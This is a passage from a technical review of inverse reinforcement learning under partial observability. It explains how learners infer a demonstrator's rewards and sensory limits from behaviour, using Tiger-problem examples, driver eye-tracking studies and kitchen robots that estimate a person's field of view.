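Djeumou and colleagues solve it by repeated approximation. They replace the product with a linear expression that is accurate near the current policy, then solve the resulting linear program while limiting how much the policy can change. Next, they calculate how often the new policy would actually visit each state. If this shows a real improvement, they accept the new policy and allow a larger change next time. Otherwise they return to the previous policy and try a smaller change. The final policy is the best among similar policies but not necessarily the best overall.

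### Giving the learner some rules

The same method can accept rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example, a designer can require that the policy avoid the traps in a maze with probability at least 0.9.

In the maze that Djeumou and colleagues tested, three corridors lead down from a passage. The middle one ends at the exit and the other two end in traps. The traveller can see only the walls next to her, so six corridor squares look the same. A policy without memory has to act the same way in all six, but one with memory can keep track of which corridor the traveller entered. The learner had ten recordings, either from a demonstrator with the same limited view or from one who could see everything.

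When the demonstrator could see everything, the learned policy without memory or rules scored 57% lower than when she had the limited view. With ten memory states, it scored only 18% lower. With the rule about traps, it scored almost the same whichever demonstrator the learner had watched. The learner in this test had to reproduce behaviour that depended on information it couldn't see, which is the reverse of the situation in the fog. Its own limited view explains part of the loss, so the 57% doesn't measure how wrong the inferred reward was.

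The rules also make it harder to tell how much the learner inferred from behaviour. In a task called Avoid, the traveller has to reach an exit without two patrolling players detecting her. Under the policy learned without a rule, she stood still until a player came near. Adding a rule made the policy optimal, but the rule required her to reach the exit undetected with a probability of more than 0.98, which is nearly a full description of the task. In another task, where the traveller had to intercept a player, the rule didn't help because the features already captured the goal.

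Djeumou and colleagues compared their planner with established ones on larger problems, including SARSOP, a leading belief-based planner. When they added random slips to one task, the time SARSOP needed rose from 14 to 81 seconds, while the time their planner needed rose from 10 to 13. On a pursuit task with 36,361 states, their planner found a policy within an hour, but SARSOP did not. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), a later version of the work, contrasts these tens of thousands of states with the tens of states in most earlier studies.

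However, these times are for planning with one fixed reward function, and the learner has to plan again every time the weights change. Each run of the planner took about an hour on the largest problems. Adding memory makes the problems larger. Ten memory states turned the 17-state model of the maze into one with 161 states. The planner scored 46 in the maze with these memory states and 39 without them. SARSOP scored 48 and was also faster on problems this small.

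The algorithm must also know the transition and observation functions, which is the main requirement of Choi and Kim's method too. Djeumou and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave removing it to future work.

### When nobody recorded what she saw

Leonardo didn't need a record of what its teacher saw, because the cone and the barriers determined it exactly. When Choi and Kim's learner has examples instead of the demonstrator's policy, it also needs her observations or beliefs, and so does Djeumou and colleagues' learner. With noisy observations, the scene and the observation model don't determine what she perceived on a particular occasion.

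A learner that sees only the demonstrator's actions can still consider every sequence of observations she might have had. Suppose the woman in Tiger listens four times and then opens the right-hand door. If she waits until one side is two growls ahead, only two of the 16 possible sequences of growls fit her actions: left-right-left-left and right-left-left-left. If the tiger's penalty were 200, she would wait until one side was three ahead, which can happen only after an odd number of growls. So the learner can rule out that penalty without knowing what she heard, as long as she doesn't make a mistake.

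This approach becomes slow as demonstrations get longer. Twenty growls can occur in more than a million different sequences, and each candidate reward function makes different sequences likely. In Tiger, the learner can group sequences by how many more growls came from one side than the other, because the demonstrator's belief depends only on that difference. Someone walking through a town has far more possible beliefs, and there are fewer such shortcuts.

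*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) learns from demonstrations without actions, which can be hard or impossible to observe. It uses a sequence of perceived states, which are estimates an agent forms from its observations so far, because keeping the full history would quickly become intractable. This helps when the demonstrator is a machine with a sensor log, but a video of a pedestrian shows her movements and not her estimate of what is around the corner.

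*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does without both the observation model and the POMDP solver by covering only tasks in which the demonstrator repeatedly decides whether to gather more evidence or stop and commit to a choice, as in a single round of Tiger. It doesn't cover the woman looking for a bakery, because she also has to choose where to go to get a better view.

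## Estimating sight and reward together

Choi and Kim's learner needs the demonstrator's observation model to infer her reward, but this model is often unknown. The learner may still be able to estimate it, because how well people see or hear affects what it makes sense for them to do. A short-sighted walker goes right up to a street sign before she turns, while someone with sharp eyes turns sooner. The demonstrator's actions are therefore evidence about her senses as well as what she wants, even if nobody recorded what she saw.

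### What behaviour reveals about the senses

Suppose the learner watches the woman in the Tiger problem without knowing whether she identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85 or 0.97, or whether meeting the tiger subtracts 20 units or 100. She knows both, and the other numbers are the same as before. If she plays perfectly, the four possibilities lead to this behaviour:

| Hearing | Tiger | What she does before opening a door | How often she meets the tiger |
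|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −100 | Listens until one side is two growls ahead | 3% |
| 0.85 | −20 | Listens once | 15% |
| 0.97 | −100 | Listens once | 3% |
| 0.97 | −20 | Listens once | 3% |

If she listens more than once, only the first row fits, so the learner knows both her hearing and her reward. If she listens once, three rows remain, and the number of times she listens can't separate them. But a learner that finds out where the tiger was can also count her mistakes. Suppose she plays 20 games, listens once in each and never meets the tiger. The probability of this is 0.54 if her accuracy is 0.97 and only 0.04 if it is 0.85. A learner that began with four equally likely possibilities would then give the sharper hearing a probability of 0.97. Its probability for the worse tiger would only move from 0.5 to 0.48, so it would have learned almost nothing about how much she minds the tiger.

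This learner never heard a growl. It relied on whether her choices suited someone with a given level of hearing and on how well they matched the true state. Sometimes even unlimited evidence of this kind is not enough to tell sight and reward apart (see "What choices alone cannot settle").

### When the learner has the same record as the expert

In *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, Makino and Takeuchi (2012) started from the problem that building a spoken dialogue system as a POMDP takes a lot of labour, because experts have to work out how users talk and how often the voice recogniser makes mistakes. A learner can estimate these things from recorded conversations by looking at how users respond to each of the system's actions. Makino and Takeuchi pointed out that this ignores evidence when an expert chose the actions, because the expert's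 choices depend on what they know about how often the recogniser fails.

Their learner has a record of the expert's actions and observations, and it assumes that she knows the true model and follows a softmax policy. Let θ stand for everything the learner doesn't know, such as her accuracy in Tiger and the rewards. The probability of the record then splits into two factors:

P(actions, growls | θ) = P(actions | growls, θ) · P(growls | actions, θ)

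To calculate the first factor, the learner solves the POMDP for a candidate θ, runs the Bayes filter on the recorded growls, and computes the probability of each of the demonstrator's actions given her belief at the time. The second factor is the probability of the growls, which doesn't depend on why she listened.

Suppose the woman hears a growl on the left, listens again, hears another growl on the left and opens the right-hand door. The learner knows that opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and β is 0.3, as in Makino and Takeuchi's Tiger experiment.

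| | Accuracy 0.85 | Accuracy 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of her choices, given the growls | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Probability of the growls | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Accurate hearing makes two growls on the same side more likely, so a learner that uses only the growls favours an accuracy of 0.97 and gives 0.85 a probability of 0.44. But a woman with an accuracy of 0.97 would usually have opened the door after the first growl. When the learner also uses her choices, the probability that her accuracy is 0.85 rises to 0.63.

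Finding the best θ is harder than finding the best rewards. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so a learner that only has to estimate rewards can easily calculate which way to adjust them. Her accuracy, on the other hand, affects every belief she forms, and through her beliefs the value of every action. Makino and Takeuchi therefore used two methods that don't need to calculate a direction:

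- The search method tries values of θ near the current one, solves the POMDP for each, and moves towards those that give the record and the prior a higher combined probability. It is fairly quick but can get stuck at a θ that is better only than its neighbours.
- The sampling method changes one parameter at a time. It draws a new value from those that the growls alone make plausible, solves the POMDP again, and calculates the probability of her choices. If the new value makes her choices more probable, the method accepts it. If not, it accepts the value with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one. Over many rounds, it visits each value about as often as that value deserves, so the samples also show how uncertain the learner should be.

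They tested both methods on a version of Tiger with four unknowns. Each estimate used one demonstration of 100 steps, or about 22 games, and they repeated the test with 100 demonstrations. For comparison, they ran a sampling method and a search method that ignored the expert's reasons. The table shows the typical error of each method (the root mean square error):

| Unknown | True value | Growls only, sampling | Growls only, search | Growls and choices, sampling | Growls and choices, search |
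|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tiger is on the left | 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Accuracy when it is on the left | 0.85 | 0.189 | 0.145 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Accuracy when it is on the right | 0.85 | 0.241 | 0.170 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| Reward for meeting the tiger | −100 | – | – | 19.4 | 22.3 |

Accounting for the expert's reasoning reduced the error in estimating her accuracy on the left to a third of the better growls-only method's error and a quarter of the other's. The growls-only methods couldn't estimate the tiger's reward at all, since growls don't depend on it.

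On average, the learner still slightly underestimated the expert's hearing accuracy, and it underestimated the tiger's harm by 14 to 18 units. The prior favoured weaker hearing and a milder tiger, and 100 steps did not completely outweigh it. These errors partly cancel in their effect on behaviour, because weaker hearing is a reason to listen more and a milder tiger is a reason to listen less. This may help to explain why the learned policies earned 1.04 and 1.09 units on average, close to the expert's 1.15. The growls-only policies earned −0.13 and −8.58.

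In a larger test, the expert sold train tickets over an unreliable voice connection. The model had 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters, two of which described recognition errors. Sampling required too much computation, but the search method found significantly better policies than the growls-only search. These policies still performed worse than the expert's, perhaps because Makino and Takeuchi gave the POMDP solver only 40 seconds for each candidate θ, so its solutions were rough.

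The method uses the same θ in both factors, which is right only if the expert knows how well she hears. If she overestimates her hearing, her choices will reflect that overestimate, while the growls will reflect her actual hearing. A single estimate fitted to both will probably fall somewhere in between. The method also needs a record of the growls. A dialogue system can log its recogniser's output, but there is no similar log of what a driver sees out of the corner of her eye.

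### Replacing the missing percepts

The solution to that problem began with a method for fully visible worlds. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) estimated the reward and the transition probabilities together. They distinguished the real transition probabilities from those the demonstrator believes to be true, since only the latter affect her choices.

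Their demonstrator follows a form of softmax choice in which future steps are softmax choices too. The soft value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over the states that might come next. Let λ (lambda) be a parameter of the transition probabilities she believes in. A small change in λ changes the value of an action by

∂Q(s, a)/∂λ = γ · Σ V(s′) · ∂P(s′ | s, a)/∂λ + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · E[∂Q(s′, a′)/∂λ]

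The first part covers the next step: if a larger λ makes good states more likely, the action becomes more valuable. The second part adds the same effect at all later steps. Herman and colleagues proved that a computer can solve this equation by starting with any guess and substituting repeatedly. The result shows how λ affects the probability of each choice:

∂log P(a | s)/∂λ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂λ − E[∂Q(s, a′)/∂λ]

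An action is therefore evidence for a larger λ if increasing λ would improve that action more than it would improve her options on average.

They tested this on a simulated traveller crossing a landscape taken from a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest, so a shortcut through the trees was risky. With few demonstrations, the learner estimated these probabilities better than one that only counted the recorded moves, because a traveller's decision to avoid the forest is evidence about the forest even if she never enters it. The simulated traveller knew the true probabilities, so the test didn't show whether the method can recover a mistaken belief about them.

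*I See What You See* (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to the demonstrator's senses. A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are the demonstrator's beliefs. The probability of moving from one belief to another depends on how noisy her senses are, so λ can be the amount of sensory noise. The sums in the first formula then run over all the beliefs she might have next, and therefore over all the percepts she might get. The learner can calculate these sums from its current estimate of λ without knowing which percepts she had. When it adds up the rewards of the recorded behaviour, it uses the true states in place of her beliefs, which makes no difference on average. The learner therefore estimates her observation model entirely from its effect on her behaviour.

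### What drivers see while they look away

Schmitt and colleagues wanted to predict how experienced drivers divide their attention between the road and a screen, so that a car could warn a novice who looks away for too long. A simplified driver shows where the evidence comes from. Her uncertainty about her position in the lane, measured as a variance v, starts at zero and rises by 1 with each step. If she still sees the road out of the corner of her eye, with noise of variance λ, her variance after each step is

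new v = (v + 1) · λ / (v + 1 + λ)

| Steps since she looked away | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing of the road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sees it with noise λ = 2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Suppose reading the screen is worth 2.5 units per step and each unit of variance subtracts 1. A driver who sees nothing of the road loses half a unit on the third step, so she should soon look back. A driver with λ = 2 still gains about 1.5 units at every step. The variance depends on where a driver looks and for how long, but not on what she perceives, so a camera that tracks her eyes records everything the learner needs to predict her glances.

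A driver who cares little about her position in the lane would also take long glances away from the road, but in a different pattern. While a driver looks away, her uncertainty and her likelihood of looking back rise steadily if she sees nothing of the road, but level off if she sees it dimly.

For the real study, Schmitt and colleagues recruited 17 drivers who had each taken at least two safety courses. They drove on a public motorway at 80, 90 and 110 km/h while cruise control managed the speed and the distance to other cars. Their only driving task was to stay in their lane. For part of the time, they also copied 30 random digits, one after another, from a head-up display, the instrument panel or the navigation screen. The researchers told them to work as quickly and accurately as they could without endangering anyone. The car recorded its movements and an infrared camera tracked the drivers'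 eyes, producing about four hours of data.

The learner estimated how much the drivers disliked drifting and steering, how much they wanted to look at the display, and how noisily they perceived their position and direction while looking at each display. Schmitt and colleagues then cut the recordings into five-second pieces and compared each one with 100 simulated continuations. The table shows the results on data the learner had not used. The first score is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual durations of glances away from the road, and the second measures how badly the learner predicted the car's movements. Lower scores are better.

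| What the learner did | Glance durations | Car's movements |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the drivers' actions, without a reward function | 0.64 | −7.00 |
| Estimated the reward, with a guessed observation model | 0.55 | −8.58 |
| Estimated the observation model from steering under random rewards, then the reward | 0.28 | −8.52 |
| Estimated the observation model and reward from steering, then the reward again | 0.27 | −8.56 |
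| Estimated both together, from steering and glances | 0.25 | −8.58 |

The guess in the second row was that drivers see nothing of their lane while looking at a display. Replacing it with an estimate halved the error in glance durations. Estimating everything together gave a further improvement that was small but statistically significant, so most of the benefit came from estimating the observation model at all.

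The guessed model mainly erred by predicting glances at the head-up display and the instrument panel that were too short. These displays are closest to the driver's view of the road, so one would expect her to see the most of the road while reading them. This makes the estimates plausible, but nobody measured what the drivers could see, so the study tests the predictions and not the observation model.

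Knowing the observation model didn't improve predictions of the car's movements. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the sensors were too inaccurate to pick up small differences, and that drivers also respond to things the model leaves out, such as a lorry in the next lane.

The joint estimation failed for one quantity, how noisily drivers perceive the road while looking straight at it. The estimates grew without limit, and the researchers had to fix the value by hand. A small wobble in steering can come from a driver misjudging her position, steering imprecisely, or both. Phatak and others had found the same problem in 1976, in one of the first attempts to estimate a person's senses and policy together. The estimates for the displays didn't have this problem because the driver's uncertainty changes during a glance, while her imprecision in steering stays the same.

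### Demonstrators who misjudge their own senses

Schmitt and colleagues assume that drivers know how well they can see and how the car responds. Inverse rational control drops this assumption. The demonstrator acts optimally given her beliefs about how the world works, which may be wrong, and the learner has to infer both her beliefs and her rewards. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow first did this for tasks with a few discrete states. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow extended it to continuous movement in the 2019 version of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, and Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) published a fuller version under the same title.

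Their test is a task that neuroscientists give to animals in virtual reality. A "firefly" blinks briefly somewhere on the ground, and the player has to go to that spot and stop. The ground's texture streams past as she moves, which gives her a noisy sense of her speed, but the texture keeps changing, so there are no landmarks. She has to work out where she is by adding up her own movements.

Suppose the firefly is 12 metres away, and the player thinks each step takes her 1.2 metres when it really takes her 1 metre. After ten steps she believes she has arrived, and she stops two metres short. A learner that assumes she knew her position would have to infer that she didn't want the firefly very much or that the last two metres weren't worth the effort. Trials with fireflies at different distances would help separate these explanations. A player who misjudges her steps falls short by the same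 fraction every time, while a player who dislikes effort reaches the near fireflies and gives up on the distant ones.

Let θ now contain the player's rewards and everything she assumes about her movements and senses. Kwon and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. They train one neural network to play well for a whole range of θ. The network receives θ as an input along with the player's current belief, so the learner doesn't have to plan again for every θ it tries.
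2. The learner starts with a guess at θ and draws 50 sequences of percepts that the player might have had, given where she went and what she did.
3. It works out what she would have believed after each percept. To do this it uses an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Bayes filter that keeps only a best guess and a measure of uncertainty around it.
4. It adjusts θ to increase the following sum, averaged over the 50 sequences, and returns to step 2.

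Σₜ [log P(oₜ | sₜ, θ) + log P(aₜ | bₜ, θ)]

The first term is higher when the percepts are plausible for someone with the demonstrator's senses, which stops the learner from explaining every odd action by a very unlikely misperception. The second term is higher when her actions suit her beliefs.

The 2019 version used a shortcut in step 2, taking only the most likely percept at each moment. If the player's perceptual errors are as likely to go one way as the other, that percept is the correct one, so the learner can represent a player who distrusts her senses but not one whose senses misled her on a particular occasion. The 2019 tests estimated only how far the player thinks each command moves her and how unpredictable she thinks her movements are, not how noisy her senses are.

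Kwon and colleagues' learner recovered parameters close to the true ones from 500 fireflies, each providing 5 to 15 moments of data. This amount of data is realistic because an animal in such an experiment does several hundred trials. With fewer fireflies, the best-fitting θ was further from the true value.

All of these players were simulations that followed the kind of model the learner was fitting. Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to a real animal wouldn't prove that the animal belongs to the family of models the learner considered. They also describe estimating rewards and assumptions together as ill-posed in general, meaning that it has no single answer unless the designer restricts the possibilities. In the firefly task, the designers know the physics of the virtual world and leave only a few numbers for the learner to estimate, but a pedestrian in a town might be wrong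 about many more things.

### Inferring a belief from a path

Kwon and colleagues' learner needs a record of the player's actions. In the laboratory it can log her commands, but when someone walks or reaches for a cup, the actions are signals to the muscles, and a camera records only the resulting movement. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, showed how to do without a record of the actions when the movements follow linear equations. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, extended the method to nonlinear movements.

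The learner keeps a belief about the demonstrator's belief and revises it with every movement. Suppose a woman tries to walk along a line. At each step she corrects half of her perceived distance from the line, with a random error whose variance is 0.25. She is exactly on the line, but the learner thinks her estimate of her position may be off, with a variance of 1. Then she moves half a metre to the left. Without the random error in her steps, this would mean she thought she was a metre too far to the right. Allowing for that error, the learner's best estimate is that she thought she was half a metre too far to the right.

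If the learner assumes she sees the line much better, with a variance of only 0.01 in her estimate, it attributes nearly all of the same movement to errors in her footwork. A single movement hardly distinguishes these errors from a wrong belief about the line, but a longer path can. A wrong belief tends to last until she gets a better look, so she errs in the same direction for several steps, whereas footwork errors change from step to step.

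For any candidate θ, the learner goes through the recorded path in this way:

1. From its current belief about her belief, it predicts where she will be next and what she will believe there.
2. It notes how probable her actual next position was under that prediction.
3. It uses that position to revise its belief about her belief, and moves on to the next step.

The likelihood of θ is the product of the probabilities from step 2. Her position and belief together are enough to predict her next move, but her position alone isn't, because what she does depends on everything she has perceived so far. In nonlinear tasks, Straub and colleagues replace the equations with linear approximations near the recorded path. The learner can then calculate the likelihood in a single pass and work out which way to adjust θ.

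They tested the method on four simulated tasks: reaching with a two-jointed arm, walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. In each task the learner had to estimate the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the noise in the movements and the noise in the senses. They drew 100 random sets of these four parameters per task and gave the learner 50 paths for each set. The comparison method had no model of limited sight. The table shows the median error as a fraction of the true value:

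| Task | Straub and colleagues' method | Without a model of limited sight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because earlier methods of this type were not designed to estimate noise. The first column matters more. An error of 0.11 is small enough for comparing two people who differ noticeably, but in the cart task half of the estimates were wrong by more than 41%, even though the demonstrator followed the learner's model. Straub and colleagues call reaching and walking human behavioural tasks, but they simulated the data for these tasks too.

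Each estimate took between half a minute and two and a half minutes on one processor core. That is fast enough for laboratory work, but too slow for a robot that estimates a person's viewing angle while the two cook together.

### Needing light or liking it

People sometimes take a detour just to see better, and a learner that assumes they can already see everything mistakes the detour for a preference. Straub and colleagues tested whether their method avoids this mistake. In their simulation, an agent has to reach a target in a room with a light on the right-hand side. The agent observes its own position with noise whose standard deviation is σ times its horizontal distance from the light. With σ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 1 metre at a distance of 5 metres and 0.2 metres at a distance of 1 metre, so one observation from the nearer position is as precise as the average of 25 independent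 observations from the farther one.

The agent's costs are

(final distance from the target)² + Σₜ [½ · (effort)² + c · (horizontal distance from the light)²]

The agent likes being near the light for its own sake if c is positive, but not if c is zero. Either a large σ or a large c could lead it to visit the light before going to the target.

Straub and colleagues simulated 100 paths of an agent with c = 0 and σ = 0.2, which went to the light first. Their learner inferred values close to the true ones, which implied that the agent went there to see. The learner without a model of limited sight inferred that the agent liked that side of the room. An assistant that relied on the second learner might keep leading the agent to the light after the agent knew its own position.

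The results were less impressive when they repeated the test with 100 random combinations of target, σ and c. Their method still estimated σ fairly well, while the comparison method failed completely. But the two methods estimated c about equally well, and the new method's estimates of the target's position varied more. Another of their simulations suggests a reason. When an agent already visited the light in order to see, making it like the light as well barely changed its path. Its behaviour then contains little evidence about c, whatever algorithm is used. It would be more informative to let the agent see clearly everywhere and check whether it still goes to the light.

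Like Kwon and colleagues' filter, the method represents a belief as a single best guess with some uncertainty around it, so it also fails when a belief doesn't fit that form. If a woman thinks a bakery is in one of two side streets, the model would place her best guess somewhere between them, inside a building. Straub and colleagues suggest replacing the single guess with a large set of sample positions, which would require more computation. They also expect trouble when their approximate planner can't solve a task, and when there are many unknown parameters, because the search can get stuck or several answers can fit equally well.

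A demonstrator's costs are hard to recover accurately in nonlinear tasks, even before the learner considers what she can sense. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) notes that the value function usually has no explicit formula when movements are nonlinear and partly random. The learner therefore has no simple equation that the demonstrator's behaviour must satisfy.

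### Helping the learner to tell them apart

Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can produce the same behaviour, so researchers look for extra information that favours one combination. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows what happens without such information when a learner estimates both the demonstrator's reward and the transition probabilities she believes in. To explain why she chose an action, the learner raises its estimates of both the action's reward and her optimism about where it leads. If she walks into a foggy street, she might think there is a 30% chance of finding bread worth 20 units to her, or a 60% chance of finding bread worth 10. Both have an expected value of 6 units. The paper uses a prior to limit how far the estimates can move, so the result depends partly on what the designer considered plausible beforehand.

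Measuring the person's senses separately gives better information. Schmitt and colleagues propose using laboratory tests of drivers' perception as a prior for their perception on the road, though they point out that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to driving. In their examples, Schultheis and colleagues treated the sensory noise as known and estimated only the costs. They argue that scientists who study movement often have accurate models of people's sensory noise but usually know much less about what people are trying to minimise.

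Recording more of the behaviour can also help. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) estimates how a system moves and the costs its controller minimises. Here the learner's view is limited rather than the demonstrator's, but the ambiguity is similar. The paper suggests reducing it by measuring some of the controller's actions as well as their results, or by studying tasks with a fixed end. A controller usually behaves differently as a deadline approaches, so the learner sees several policies that come from the same costs.

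All of these methods treat the quality of a person's senses as fixed, although the drivers could at least choose where to look. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes economists' models of rational inattention, in which a person can learn as much about the state as she likes but gives up some reward for each bit of information. The learner then estimates her rewards and the size of this penalty, instead of a fixed level of noise. The two kinds of model predict different behavior when rewards change. If the prize behind the door became ten times as valuable, a woman with poor hearing would hear each growl as badly as before, while a woman who had been saving herself the effort would start to listen more carefully.

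## Robots that estimate a person's field of view while working with them

Researchers can spend hours analyzing recordings to estimate what a driver can sense, but a robot that shares a kitchen with someone needs to know what that person can see while they are working together. The robot can assume a rule for what people see, track where the person stands and faces, and calculate what they must have seen. Alternatively, it can leave part of the rule unspecified and estimate that part from what the person does.

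### Calculating what someone must have seen

The household robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* keeps one map of the objects in the home for itself and another for the person. When it calculates geometrically that the person has seen an object, it copies the object's location from its own map to theirs. In the main test, a simulated person comes home to find most of their things moved, and the robot follows them from room to room for about a minute.

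The robot's estimates of where the person believed objects to be were off by about 0.36 metres on average. This could mean that every location was slightly wrong, or that most were right and a few were in the wrong room. Giving the robot the true positions of the objects and the person didn't reduce the error, so its cameras were not the main problem. Because the simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs in the same way as the robot, the test measures how well the robot keeps track of objects, but not whether real people notice everything in their line of sight.

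*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, from the same laboratory, reports a study in which 30 people played a cooking game that paused every 30 seconds to ask them about the kitchen. A model that tracked what had been in each player's view agreed with their answers only about 55 to 75% of the time, even when the robot could see the whole kitchen. The players' answers matched the true state of the kitchen about as often, so a robot that assumed they knew everything would have predicted their answers about equally well. Players soon saw most of the changes that mattered, but they didn't always remember them.

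Eye tracking alone doesn't reliably show what a person has noticed. Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, in *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, asked 20 people in a driving simulator to press a button whenever they noticed a vehicle or pedestrian. A simple rule that counted drivers as aware of anything they had looked at in the last ten seconds was right 46.9% of the time, worse than always answering "unaware" (53.0%). People notice some things out of the corner of their eye, and their gaze can pass over others without their noticing. A neural network that learned from the drivers' gaze and the layout of the scene was right 72.3% of the time.

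### Walking where the person will look

In *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, a robot uses the geometry of a person's view to decide how to move. It cooks steak with a person who sees within a fixed 120-degree cone and registers an object only after it has been in view for three timesteps. If the robot fetches an onion behind the person's back, the person may waste time on a job that no longer needs doing. The robot simulates short sequences of moves and estimates how each would change what the person knows and how soon the meal would be ready. In one kitchen, it walks beside the person with the onion for three timesteps before putting it on the chopping board. The robot treats the 120-degree angle as known, though it is uncertain about what the person will do next.

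In simulation, teams with the view-aware robot needed 152.1 actions on average, compared with 165.1 for teams whose robot assumed the person could see everything. The researchers then tested both robots with 27 people in two kitchens. In one, participants working with the view-aware robot had more accurate knowledge of the kitchen and interrupted their own tasks less often. In the other, built around an island, there was no significant difference. The researchers suggest this was because people could see the whole kitchen when they delivered a dish to the island. Some participants also found the robot's movements confusing.

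The screen blacked out everything beyond the 120-degree cone, so the robot's assumption about the participants' view was correct by design. Outside a game, the robot could easily assume the wrong angle.

### Estimating the angle from actions

The robot that Fu and colleagues designed has to find out the width θ of the person's cone of vision. It gives each candidate angle a probability and revises these probabilities after every action the person takes:

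new P(θ) ∝ P(action | history, θ) · old P(θ)

For each candidate angle, the robot works out what someone with that field of view would have seen and still remember, then uses fixed rules to predict what they would probably do. In the kitchen, the person chooses the highest-priority job that seems possible from what they remember, and takes the shortest route to it. Cooking the meat, for example, requires raw meat and an empty grill. On the road, a driver moves to a faster lane if it looks free and no visible car is in the way.

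Suppose three candidate angles are equally likely at the start, and the rules predict a cook's action correctly 90% of the time. The cook needs a plate but walks past one that is 40 degrees to her side. Later she needs an onion and turns straight to one that is 20 degrees to her side.

| Angle | Reach to each side | Walks past the plate | Turns to the onion | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
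| 30° | 15° | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 60° | 30° | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 90° | 45° | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Only the 60-degree cone explains both actions. The rules also make this calculation fast, because the robot doesn't have to solve a POMDP for each angle. In the cooking game, the robot took 91 milliseconds on average to choose an action, including the time spent simulating what would happen next.

The example assumes that the robot knows what the cook needs. If she is equally likely to be doing another job, during which she would walk past the plate 90% of the time whether or not she could see it, then walking past it is much weaker evidence. On its own, it would lower the probability of the 90-degree cone from 0.33 to 0.22, instead of to 0.05.

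Fu and colleagues recognise that sight and intentions have to be inferred together, but their update assigns probabilities only to field-of-view angles. They model intentions with fixed rules, which give every cook the same priorities and choose her next job based on what she remembers. These rules can't represent a cook who sees the plate but would rather start with the onions. The robot would make the reverse of the full-view error by treating her preference as evidence of a narrow view.

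The robot also assumes that the angle stays the same throughout an interaction, although part of the reason for estimating it was that people's attention varies. If five actions in a row each favour the 90-degree cone over the 30-degree one by nine to one, the wide cone becomes about 59,000 times as likely as the narrow one. If the cook then becomes absorbed in chopping and stops looking around, it takes five actions that favour the narrow cone equally strongly to bring the odds back to even. The robot could adapt faster if its model allowed the angle to change over time, which Fu and colleagues leave to future work.

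### Steering into or out of view

The robot uses its estimate to adjust the choices of an ordinary planner, which needn't know anything about sight. It picks the action a with the lowest value of

−log π(a) + λ · Σ P(θ) · C(a, θ)

Here π(a) is the probability that the planner assigns to action a, and C(a, θ) is the fraction of the next few moments that the robot would spend in view of someone with angle θ. A negative λ (lambda) steers the robot into view, a positive one steers it out, and zero leaves the planner's choice unchanged.

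Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.6 to fetching a plate and 0.4 to fetching an onion. The robot would be in view an estimated 20% of the time if it fetched the plate and 70% if it fetched the onion. The robot chooses the job with the lower score. With λ = −1, the plate scores 0.31 and the onion 0.22, so it fetches the onion. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.71 and 1.62, so it fetches the plate. In the cooking game, this filter chooses only among the planner's top three jobs and rejects any that would take much longer than the planner's first choice. It is inactive until the estimate of the angle is fairly certain.

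Fu and colleagues tested the filter with simulated cooks in four kitchens. The cooks had viewing angles of 30, 60, 90 or 360 degrees, and each game ended after three dishes or 400 timesteps. The table shows the average number of dishes delivered:

| Robot's planner | No filter | Staying out of view | Staying in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the person | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Keeps out of the person's way | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.39 |
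| Infers the person's job, assuming full sight | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.06 |

Staying in view helped with every planner.

On a simulated motorway, the filter controlled the acceleration of the cars around the driver, and keeping those cars out of the driver's view usually worked better. When a trained neural network controlled the traffic, this reduced collisions from 4.03 to 2.62 per one-minute session. With a standard car-following model, it reduced collisions for drivers with 60- and 90-degree views, who also travelled about 180 metres further. It didn't help drivers with a 30-degree view in that traffic. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow view, because these drivers mostly hit cars they never saw.

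Twelve people then played both games wearing a mask that limited their field of view to 30 degrees for half of them and 60 degrees for the other half. In the kitchen game, the robot used the planner that assumed full sight. Participants completed 11.75 jobs on average when the robot stayed in view, 5.67 when it stayed out of view and 3.17 when there was no filter. They delivered seven dishes in total, six of them with the in-view robot, and ten of the twelve ranked that robot best.

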